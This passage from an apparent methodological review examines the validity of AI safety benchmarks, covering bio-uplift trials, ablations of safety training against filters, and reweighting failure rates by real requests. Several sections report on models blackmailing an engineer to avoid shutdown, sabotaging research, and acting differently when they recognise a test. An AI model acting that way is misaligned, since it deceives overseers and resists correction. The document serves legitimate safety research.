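A clinician could check the reason for each of these choices. But the scale was made for human therapists, and a clinician who accepts the scale might still doubt that warmth from a chatbot helps a suicidal teenager as a therapist's would. The automated grader is another weak point. It agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 items, which is compatible with a true rate from about 59% to 88%. Most disagreements came when the expert saw a meaning beyond the explicit wording, which is worrying because the benchmark includes indirect disclosures.

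### A threat model or a procedure as the standard

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how someone could cause harm, and a test has model validity to the extent that it matches those steps. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) designed five laboratory tasks to model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus not known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. To simulate a novice working without help, participants received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

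The tasks also differed from the threat model. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one process, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of this kind. These differences made the tasks easier than carrying out the threat, so a failure would be more informative than a success. However, the eight-week time limit made the tasks harder, which would make a failure less informative.

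Method validity involves a comparison with an established procedure. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, adapted a risk-assessment process from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their scheme, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it for a decision, and 196 measures that reduce the danger. Each failure has a severity s between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. A measure that cuts the likelihood by a share a and the severity by a share b earns:

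points = s × [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)]

For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting the number of runs cuts the likelihood by 70%, so it scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points.

All 26 benchmarks that McGregor and colleagues scored left significant risk in at least one of five areas, and 16 did nothing to reduce the risk of defining a task too broadly for the benchmark to cover. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, had the highest average score, 74 out of 100, but its authors include a member of the BenchRisk team. Strictly, BenchRisk is what follows NIST's procedure here, but a benchmark's builders could make a method claim of their own by showing that they identified, rated and reduced the risks of failure as the procedure requires.

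The severities and likelihoods are experts' estimates, which can differ. When five reviewers separately scored one benchmark of social bias, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures (a kappa of 0.53). BenchRisk scores also showed no significant relation to scores from BetterBench, another scheme for rating benchmark quality. BetterBench gives credit for accessible test data, while BenchRisk treats access as a risk because developers may train on the data. Whether a design is good therefore depends on who will use the scores. Open test data helps a researcher reproduce a result, but it can make the scores misleading for a buyer who wants to know how a model handles requests that weren't in its training data.

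### The looser match with content validity

The nearest idea in psychometrics is content validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it as whether a task's content represents all the important aspects of what the test is meant to measure. For a refusal benchmark, reviewers would list the kinds of harmful request and check that the items cover them. In the paper's example of poor coverage, mathematics questions borrowed from an exam that bans calculators use convenient numbers, so scores on them would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

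Theory and model validity come close to content validity when the theory or threat model describes the whole domain. Instance validity can diverge completely from content validity, because two benchmarks may have the same coverage and the same gap. Method validity mainly concerns how the builders worked, and a team can follow NIST's process and still write poor items. Characteristic validity also extends to scoring rules and documentation. Even if R-Judge's records covered every kind of agent accident, the F1 score would still reward always answering "unsafe". None of these comparisons shows whether a single tendency underlies the answers. Statistical tests like those in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) address that question.

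### Two reviews of benchmark design

To assess safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues searched conference proceedings and preprints for papers that introduced one. Two authors first coded ten benchmarks separately and compared their answers to settle the definitions. The team then coded in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, at about 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 to confirm that no more appeared. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the result.

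| Design feature | Benchmarks, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Tests only predefined, known risks | 170 (81%) |
| Uses pass-or-fail proportions as its main or only measure | 166 (79%) |
| Relies on single-turn interactions | 143 (68%) |
| Grounds its definitions or measures in an established framework or standard | 79 (38%) |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 (34%) |
| Grades the severity of harm | 36 (17%) |
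| Grades severity and gives a principled reason for the grades | 14 (7%) |

The stopping rule is better suited to finding every kind of flaw than to estimating how common each one is. A checker who can see the first coder's answer may also be reluctant to disagree with it. Yu and colleagues describe the counts as indicative trends.

A benchmark with any of these features can still be valid for some purposes. A single-turn test suits a claim about single requests but not one about manipulation over a long conversation. The heavy reliance on known risks is more troubling for a broad claim of safety. Of the 40 benchmarks that go beyond known risks, 33 look for new forms of anticipated risks, and only two are designed to reveal wholly unforeseen behaviour.

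Bean and colleagues reviewed language-model benchmarks of all kinds, about 8% of them concerned with alignment. They filtered 46,114 conference papers by keyword and then with a language model, and 29 experts selected and coded 445 of those that remained. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Alignment terms such as "harmlessness" were a common example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items only from readily available data.

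Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, while 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity and 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting. The comparison with a more realistic setting matters most for predicting deployed behaviour, because it begins to test whether the design choices were right.

The expert reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice and agreed moderately, with a mean Brennan–Prediger kappa of 0.524. This kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible answers, so on a yes-or-no question, 0.524 would mean agreement on about 76% of papers. If experts disagree on about a quarter of such features, one expert's approval of a design is fairly weak evidence.

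### What developers say about agreement and use

The people who build safety benchmarks face the same disagreements. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One had worked on mental health, where even clinicians struggled to agree on what counted as harm. He organised training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring their ratings closer together. Another considered disagreement part of the subject, since people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes, and wanted benchmarks to represent the full range of views.

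Both approaches have drawbacks. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also lead raters to defer to a confident colleague, so agreement reached through discussion is weaker evidence that they share a concept of harm. Keeping every view makes a single score hard to interpret. A benchmark could instead give a separate score for each group of raters, so that a buyer could use the score from the group most like its own customers.

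The interviews also suggest that published benchmarks play a small part in companies' safety work. Participants in industry said they relied on internal evaluations that drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour). Developers often did not know whether anyone used their published benchmarks, and only one of the five updated theirs regularly. Li and colleagues held only five interviews and recruited through professional contacts and social media, so they cannot show how common these practices are. But a developer who never learns how models behaved in use cannot tell which design choices were mistaken.

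### A well-designed test that does not predict

Experts could endorse every feature of a benchmark whose scores have no relation to how models behave in deployment. It would then be false to claim that the benchmark forecasts behaviour, even if its items do match a theory of harm. A buyer who hears that experts designed a test carefully could be misled into assuming that it predicts behaviour.

Tests of biological knowledge are a partial example. Experts wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to language models averaged 0.277 on it, compared with 0.051 for novices who had only the internet. In a laboratory study, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or with the leading models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) grew cells, assembled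 DNA and produced a virus, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27.0% would succeed with AI and 12.0% without. The cell-growing task, by contrast, proved much easier than expected, and 55.3% of the internet-only group completed it. Expert opinion was therefore wrong in both directions about which steps would stop a beginner, and reviewers need to know this to judge whether a test covers the threat. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask a model or recognise a wrong answer. A test written by experts in technical language can miss these difficulties.

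The trial does not rule out that the tests have some predictive value. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis designed after the trial estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The tests probably exaggerated how much these models helped novices, but the size of the exaggeration is uncertain. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and users' skills keep improving.

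### When the harm is rare and catastrophic

One reply is that, for a rare catastrophe, design may be all that anyone can judge in advance. Nobody can run a trial with a real epidemic, and evaluators can learn almost nothing about rare failures from a clean record on a test of ordinary size. Even with a safe substitute, a trial would need roughly 900 people for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, taking the internet-only group's success rate as the baseline.

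Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long worked under this constraint. According to Yu and colleagues, these engineers estimate risks with models they know are approximate and incomplete. They use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk, then add safety margins and qualitative analysis. Critics object that such modelling suits AI badly because AI failures arise from interactions between people and systems, not from random faults in components. Yu and colleagues answer that the same is true of every complex engineered system. This answer is only partial, because reactor engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and AI evaluators have few comparable figures.

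Yu and colleagues also propose treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment. This works only if the test is no harder than real use, and OpenAI's Challenging Prompts is harder.

The reply is right that evaluators must rely more on a test's design as outcomes become rarer, but they can still test parts of that design. They can safely observe some steps of a threat model, as Hong and colleagues did, and correct the model where experts guessed wrong. For the remaining steps, a developer can defend the claim that named experts judge the test to cover them. A claim that the catastrophe is unlikely also needs an estimate of how probable each step is, which a review of the test's design cannot provide.

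## Causal validity: what produced the safe result?

A developer can forecast how often a model will refuse harmful requests without knowing why it refuses. Safety training may produce the refusals, a filter may block the requests before they reach the model, or the model may refuse because it recognises a test. All three could give the same score, but they imply different results when a customer switches off the filter or an ordinary user makes the request.

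In Larsen and colleagues' framework, a causal claim attributes a result to one part of an artifact. Someone who asks what caused a safe test result may be asking about any of three claims, and each needs its own comparison.

| Causal claim | What the researcher changes | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training produced the safe behaviour | The training, while the rest of the model's history stays the same | The framework, with the model as focal artifact |
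| A safeguard around the model produced the safe behaviour | The safeguard, while the model stays the same | The framework, with the whole product as focal artifact |
| The intended construct produced the score | The model's tendency to behave safely, while the test stays the same | The definition of validity by Borsboom and colleagues |

Training is an unusual "part" because the developer can't remove it from a finished model. To test its effect, the developer has to train another model without that training. A filter or a system prompt is easier to remove, but it belongs to the product, not the model. Larsen and colleagues allow for this by letting researchers treat a larger system as the artifact and make causal claims about its components.

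The claim about the construct falls outside the framework's causal types, because a model's tendency to refuse is not a part of the benchmark.

### How an ablation works

Ablation means removing or replacing one part of a system to see what changes. Larsen and colleagues trace it to Newell's work in 1975. In one of their examples, the builders of CyberGate, a text-analysis system, separately evaluated its topic, opinion, style, genre and interaction features.

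Suppose a developer wants to know whether safety training produces its model's refusals. It first writes down the result it wants to explain, here the share of 1,000 harmful requests that the model refuses, so that it can't switch to a more flattering measure later. It then trains a second version from the copy of the model saved just before safety training. This version should train on neutral conversations in place of the safety examples, then go through all the later stages in the same order. If it skipped the safety stage instead, the two versions would differ in how much training they had as well as in its content.

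Both versions then answer the same requests, with the same system prompt, tools, sampling settings and number of attempts. The same grader marks them all, and people check that the grader is equally accurate on both versions' replies.

The developer should repeat the training several times if it can afford to, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models. Testing more requests does not reduce the uncertainty this causes, because a single pair of models provides only one observation of the training's effect.

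The developer also has to check that the change did not damage something else. A model might refuse fewer harmful requests because it can no longer interpret them correctly. Similar scores on ordinary tasks before and after the change would make this explanation less likely.

Changes to real products often alter several things at once. Anthropic repeated its behavioural audit of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 with their classifiers (automated filters) switched on. Fable had all the classifiers and could pass a blocked conversation to another model, while Mythos had no cybersecurity classifiers and never passed conversations on. Anthropic attributes Mythos's slightly higher score for help with forbidden cyberattacks to the missing classifiers. It also reports that passing conversations to less aligned models made several of Fable's scores slightly worse. Both explanations are plausible,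 and the two models share weights, so differences in training can't explain the scores. But comparing these two configurations alone can't separate the effect of the classifiers from the effect of switching models.

### When the parts interact

Even a clean ablation can mislead when two parts do the same job. Suppose a developer tests every combination of safety training and a filter, and counts the harmful replies that reach the user for each 1,000 harmful requests. These numbers are invented:

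| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 800 | 60 |
| Safety training | 40 | 10 |

If the developer removes only the training from the full product, harmful replies rise from 10 to 60, so the training seems to prevent 50. If it removes only the filter, they rise to 40, so the filter seems to prevent 30. These figures add up to 80, but the full product prevents 790. The missing 710 are replies that either part would have stopped on its own.

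Starting from the bare model produces the opposite error. The training alone prevents 760 harmful replies and the filter alone prevents 740, which adds up to 1,500, nearly twice the true total. The size of the interaction is:

interaction = both − training only − filter only + neither = 10 − 40 − 60 + 800 = 710

An interaction of zero would mean that the two effects add up. When they don't, the developer can average each part's contribution over the two orders in which it could add them. This credits the training with preventing (760 + 50) / 2 = 405 harmful replies and the filter with preventing (740 + 30) / 2 = 385. These shares add up to 790, but they follow from a rule for dividing credit, so no experiment could show that the training "really" prevents 405 harmful replies.

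Some overlap would occur even if the two parts worked independently. The training lets through 5% of the bare model's harmful replies (40 of 800), and the filter lets through 7.5% (60 of 800). If the filter caught the same share of the trained model's harmful replies, only 800 × 0.05 × 0.075 = 3 would remain. Instead, 10 remain, so the two parts tend to miss the same requests. A developer who multiplied the two failure rates would underestimate the number of remaining harmful replies by a factor of more than three.

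Parts can also depend on each other. Suppose the training only teaches the model to attach a warning label to harmful replies, and the filter only blocks replies with that label. Removing either part would raise the number from 10 to 800, so each would seem responsible for the whole reduction. Testing every combination reveals such patterns, but each added part doubles the number of combinations, so ten parts would require 1,024 versions of the product.

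### Training that improved a test but not the audits

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) varied the training of Anthropic's models to find out what reduces "agentic misalignment". The tests for this behaviour place an AI agent in a fictional scenario where it has a goal and discovers an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In most of the experiments, the researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. Both models had finished pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, before Anthropic published the scenarios, so they could not have learned about the scenarios from that text.

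The table gives Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned behaviour across three scenarios, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training data are measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Added training data | Size | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
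| Similar cases, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of such cases | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of these comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the differences.

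Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Training on the advice data gave the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's audit, which shows that the audits could detect an improvement.

Kutasov and colleagues think that training on near copies of the test treats one symptom of a wider failure. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They conclude that in unfamiliar agentic scenarios, the model fell back on expectations about AI that it had learned in pretraining, probably in part from science fiction. Two experiments fit this explanation. Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misalignment even though they did not target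 the test scenarios.

A model that practises on thousands of similar temptations can learn how to act in those situations without learning a principle that applies elsewhere. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model could not have learned behaviour specific to the test's scenes from those data, so it must have learned something that carried over from advice to action.

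Training on cases like the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour, so the causal claim about training holds. The claim about the construct does not hold if the construct is a general tendency to misbehave, because the audits found no matching improvement. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

Kutasov and colleagues are less certain about which feature of the advice data made the difference. Claude helped write these data in six steps, and they tested the effect of removing two of the steps, one at a time. Without the step that revised the users' questions, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for its models, the rate was 19%, only three percentage points below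 the rate with no added training. They credit this step with a 19-fold reduction, which fairly describes the effect of removing it from the full method. But the step might achieve less with worse first drafts, and they can't test that by removing one step at a time.

In another of their experiments, they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to safety training but left the users' requests unchanged. The model improved faster on the test scenarios, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. This result supports training on more varied material, but because they made both changes together, it does not show how much the tools contributed.

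The effect of a round of fine-tuning also depends on what the model learned before it. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution before reinforcement learning (training that rewards good responses), the benefit persisted and the two methods reinforced each other. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different descriptions of desired behaviour, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values.

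### Does recognising a test cause better behaviour?

A model might also behave well because it recognises a test, in which case part of the safe result would disappear in ordinary use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that link statements such as "this appears to be a test" in a model's written reasoning with more refusals.

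That correlation has several possible explanations. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions looks like a test item and is also easy to recognise as harmful, so it could produce both the statement about testing and the refusal. A model that is already going to refuse might mention testing as an extra reason. A trait of the model, such as sycophancy, could also produce both. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic, or eager to please, increased their evaluation awareness. A sycophantic model might look for signs of what researchers want and then provide it.

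A model's statements are also a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared stated awareness in six open models with an internal signal that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. This is partly because no model stated awareness in more than 6.1% of its replies, and with so few cases even perfect agreement would give a correlation of only about 0.4. But in four of the six models, the signal tracked stated awareness no better than a random direction in the model's internal activity did.

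The kind of test a model describes in its reasoning also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates cases where Qwen3-32B's reasoning describes a test of ability from cases where it describes a test of safety. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability. A single count of "aware" replies would combine these opposite cases.

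Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing awareness themselves, most simply by telling the model that it is being tested. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a forum post, describes a system prompt announcing that safety researchers would review the response. The prompt made Claude Opus 4.7 about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, but made Qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning. The prompt clearly affected behaviour, but perhaps not only by changing whether the models believed they were being tested. The mention of safety researchers might also have seemed to give them a legitimate reason to answer.

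The wording of such prompts matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to produce a marker when it detects an evaluation. Telling the model that a scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can evaluate deployed models too.

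Another approach is to remove the statements and check whether the behaviour remains. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data code expects) more often in test-like settings. They then resampled the models' reasoning until they detected no mention of testing. The remaining gap in type-hint use between test-like and ordinary settings was 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. The results show that the behaviour can persist without the statements, but they don't show that it is common, because the researchers had trained it into the models.

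### Changing awareness inside the model

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity along a direction that researchers associate with a concept, such as being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* uses this method to make models more or less aware of testing. It warns that this awareness can also make models comply more readily with harmful requests if they see no real consequences.

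According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, steering the model against signs of testing and monitoring made it cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts. The steering had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. However, across six steering conditions, greater evaluation awareness was generally associated with more misaligned behaviour.

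These experiments are hard to interpret because the direction for "being tested" may overlap with the direction for "refuse". If they do overlap, steering against test awareness would reduce refusals directly, even if the model's beliefs about the test had no effect on them.

Feng and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They identified which of a model's neurons were more or less active during sentences that mentioned a test than during the rest of the same reasoning. They then held the neurons that differed most at their average level from the other sentences. Before this change, models stated awareness in 12.6% to 51.8% of replies, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced this to at most 1.4%. Fixing 5,000 random neurons had little effect, so general disruption did not cause the fall.

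In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, fixing these neurons also reduced refusals, even on questions where the model never mentioned a test. When Feng and colleagues fixed 30,000 neurons, the refusal rate on those questions fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when random neurons were fixed. This suggests that refusals did not fall only because the model stopped mentioning tests.

They then repeated the intervention while preserving the neurons' combined effect along the model's refusal direction. Stated awareness stayed low, but about half of the lost refusals returned. This let them divide the fall in refusals on 440 questions, with three runs of each, into three parts:

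- The refusal direction accounted for 48% to 57% of the fall, depending on how many neurons they fixed.
- A further 39% to 47% occurred in replies that had never mentioned a test. Unstated awareness might explain this part, but so might other changes inside the model.
- Only 4% to 10% occurred in replies that had originally mentioned a test, and this share was not clearly different from zero.

A researcher who saw only that awareness and refusals fell together could have attributed the whole drop in refusals to the drop in awareness. In QwQ-32B, removing the model's statements of awareness explains very little of the drop in refusals, and a direct effect on refusal explains about half. Unstated awareness could still explain nearly half. These estimates come from one model and depend on having found the right refusal direction.

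No intervention can settle how much unstated awareness matters without a good way to measure that awareness. Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread can extract signs of it from a model's internals. Nobody can observe the model's beliefs to confirm those signs, so the researchers check that the signs are more common in test transcripts than in real use and become rarer when they make the tests more realistic. *Why did my model do that?* adds that a model may notice an artificial setting without working out what the test measures. An experiment that treats these two kinds of awareness as the same could suppress one and leave the other.

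These experiments show that cues about testing can change behaviour, but the direction of the effect depends on the model, the wording and the behaviour in question. They therefore do not support a general rule that recognising a test makes models safer.

### Does a safety claim need a known cause?

The argument for requiring causal evidence is that a safe result depends on conditions, some of which will change. Developers update their models, and customers write their own system prompts or turn off filters. A developer who doesn't know which conditions matter can't tell which changes are dangerous. In the invented example, tests of the full product find 10 harmful replies per 1,000 harmful requests. These tests don't show that the figure rises to 40 if a customer turns off the filter, or to 60 if a customer's fine-tuning undoes the safety training.

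People often make good predictions without knowing the cause. A falling barometer is a sign of a coming storm, even though the barometer has no effect on the weather. The framework allows criterion claims without causal ones. OpenAI's forecast of a threefold rise in lying about tools would have been just as accurate if nobody could explain the rise.

Prediction is enough when people use the same product the developer tested, their requests resemble those in the test sample, and someone keeps checking the outcomes. A company choosing a chat assistant for the next few months may need nothing more. But a safety score can stop predicting behaviour when the setting changes, just as a barometer no longer predicts the weather outside once it is in a pressurised aircraft cabin.

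Training on the test can also make predictions from its score unreliable. Kutasov and colleagues regarded blackmail in their scenarios as a sign of a much broader failure of alignment. Training on similar scenarios reduced the blackmail without improving audit results, so anyone who still treated the blackmail score as a measure of broader alignment would have been too optimistic. To interpret a better score, a reader needs to know what the developer changed to achieve it.

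Causal evidence is limited because every ablation takes place in a particular model with particular safeguards. A developer who wants to apply the result to its next model must either assume that the parts will combine in the same way or repeat the experiment. An ablation can also show that a part matters without showing why. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, which limits their ability to predict what those methods will do in new settings.

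Causal evidence matters most when a harm is too rare or too severe for anyone to wait and see whether a prediction holds. Ablations are also weakest in these cases, because a developer can only measure how a safeguard affects milder or simulated versions of the harm.

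## Context validity: from the test setting to real use

An ablation shows what a safeguard did in one experiment, and a benchmark score also comes from a single setting. A context claim is about where else the result holds. The claim has ecological validity if it is supported by results from the intended kind of setting, and external validity if it is supported by results from more than one setting.

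A result can have ecological validity without external validity, or the reverse. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. If its staff test the chatbot inside the patient portal on real questions from patients, the result has ecological validity for that hospital, even if nobody tests the chatbot anywhere else. If a developer finds the same failure rate in a bank, a school and a software company, the result has some external validity, but the hospital still has no evidence about how the chatbot performs with patients.

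The table lists the main ways in which a test can differ from real use.

| What can differ | In a typical safety benchmark | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Mostly harmful, and often blunt | Mostly harmless, with some harmful ones that are vague or disguised |
| Users | A script that sends each item | People who rephrase, try again and share tricks |
| Tools | None, or imitations | Live websites, files and email |
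| System instructions | None, or the developer's own | Whatever each customer writes |
| Length of interaction | One message and one reply | Long conversations, or tasks with hundreds of steps |
| Oversight | A grader marks every reply | Filters, automated monitors and occasional human review |

### Adjusting for a different mix of requests

Evaluators can correct for a difference in the mix of requests if they know how the model handles each type. Let s be the share of deployed requests that belong to a type, and let f be the model's failure rate on that type in the test. The estimated failure rate in deployment, for k types, is:

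deployed failure rate = s₁ × f₁ + s₂ × f₂ + … + sₖ × fₖ

A benchmark's overall failure rate follows the same formula, but with shares that its builders chose. Those shares can decide which of two models looks safer, as in this invented example:

| | Type A | Type B | Even mix | 90% A, 10% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 10% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Model 2 | 6% | 5% | 5.5% | 5.9% |

Model 2 does better on a benchmark with equal numbers of type A and type B requests. But a customer whose users send nine type A requests for every type B request would have half as many failures with Model 1 as with Model 2. Model 1 is the better choice whenever type A makes up more than five-ninths (about 56%) of requests.

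The estimate depends on several assumptions. The types must cover everything users ask, because a kind of request missing from the test has no failure rate to weight. Within each type, test items must cause failures as often as real requests do. This condition is hard to meet when test builders pick difficult items, or when a category such as self-harm includes both a student's essay question and a message from someone in crisis. The product must also have the same system prompt, tools and filters in the test and in real use, and the grader must be equally accurate in both.

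The shares must also stay the same when the model changes. They might not, because users may rephrase a refused request and try again, and people pass on jailbreaks that work.

Reweighting can also make an estimate much less precise. If n is the number of test items of each type, the standard error is:

standard error = √(s₁² × f₁ × (1 − f₁) / n₁ + … + sₖ² × fₖ × (1 − fₖ) / nₖ)

For Model 1 and the 90/10 mix, a test with 500 items of each type gives a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If only 20 of the 1,000 items were of type A, the standard error would be 2.8 points, as large as the estimate.

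### Refusal rates weighted by real requests

Yu and colleagues apply this formula to one type of request at a time, multiplying its failure rate by its frequency. They take Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates from AIR 2024 and the frequencies from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024.

Two rows of their main table contain a mistake. The table gives an exposure of about 1,150 failures per 100,000 requests for violence and extremism and about 120 for sexual content, but the printed refusal rates produce those results only if the two frequencies trade places. A fuller table in their appendix shows that the frequencies were right. The main table had swapped the refusal rates and results of the two categories. These are the figures with the correct pairing:

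| Category | Test requests refused | Share of real requests | Estimated failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The largest exposure is therefore to sexual content, although the main text gives it as violence and extremism. Exposure to sexual content is about 1,000 times that for self-harm. This ratio is the product of a factor of about nine from differences in the model's refusal rates and a factor of nearly 120 from differences in how often people make the requests.

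Yu and colleagues say that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models. It does within a category, where every model's failure rate gets the same weight, but the ranking can change when categories are added together. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refused more often than the smaller Llama 3 model in three of the four categories and had a higher average across all four (85.1% against 82.9%). But Opus refused only 68.8% of requests for sexual content, compared with 80.2% for Llama. Weighted by the WildChat frequencies, the four categories add up to about 2,000 failures per 100,000 requests for Opus and 1,370 for Llama.

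This does not show that Llama was the safer model. The total counts a sexual story and advice on a terrorist attack as one failure each. The frequencies come from people who agreed to publish their conversations in exchange for free access to a chatbot. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this sampling bias and intend the figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

They also suggest that benchmarks could sample requests in proportion to real use. The average score would then need no adjustment, but only one item in 2,000 would concern self-harm. A benchmark that covers rare and serious harms needs many more such items than that, so weighting the results afterwards is usually better.

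Each step from a test score to actual harm needs another estimate. Yu and colleagues, for example, estimate the copyright liability of a platform that handles 3.65 million queries a year. They multiply the number of queries by four other figures: GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on jailbroken copyright requests, the 1% of WildChat interactions that contain well-known jailbreaks, a chance of about one in 500 that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, and a typical award of about $32,000. After rounding to powers of ten, they get about $10,000 a year. The calculation treats every jailbreak as a copyright request, because nobody knows the true share. It also bases the chance of a lawsuit on the ratio of lawsuits to takedown notices, which assumes that rights holders notice every infringing reply. Awards alone vary so much that the result could be anywhere from $100 to $1 million.

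### Which differences caused OpenAI's errors

OpenAI's forecasting experiment did not need such weights because it sampled its conversations at random from real use. Its errors therefore help show how much other differences between the test setting and real use matter.

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error by having GPT-5.4 continue two sets of conversations. One set came from the period when people were using its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and the other from GPT-5.4's own time in use. The model and the simulated environment were the same for both sets, so any difference between the two simulated rates came from the older conversations. A difference between the rate simulated on GPT-5.4's own conversations and the rate in real use came from the environment, such as a browser tool that worked differently in the simulation. The two errors multiply:

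actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate simulated on new conversations) × (rate simulated on new conversations / forecast)

Williams and colleagues found that the errors from the environment and from the older conversations could partly cancel. If the environment made a behaviour three times too rare in simulation and the older conversations made it three times too common, the forecast would be exactly right, but only by luck.

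With a perfect test environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. The environment's main fault was probably that the team generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on. The team says it has since addressed this problem.

This is encouraging because a developer has no way to obtain next year's requests, although it can copy its own software. However, the conversations with GPT-5.2 came less than four months before those with GPT-5.4, in the same product, so users had little time to change what they asked for. Williams and colleagues warn that the result may not hold when a new model brings a large change in capabilities.

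The simulation generated only one reply per conversation, so it could not show how a user would have responded or what the model would have done ten messages later. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. That result may hold for ordinary chat, but an agent's later steps depend heavily on what its earlier steps did to files and websites.

### Public conversations as a second setting

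WildChat offers a limited test of external validity, since its users, dates and original models all differ from those in OpenAI's recent data. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models write new final replies to 100,000 random WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in ChatGPT. As forecasts of the ChatGPT rates, the WildChat rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. For a given kind of misbehaviour, the WildChat rates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

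Outside researchers usually cannot read a model's full reasoning, which can reveal that the model knew a statement was false. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

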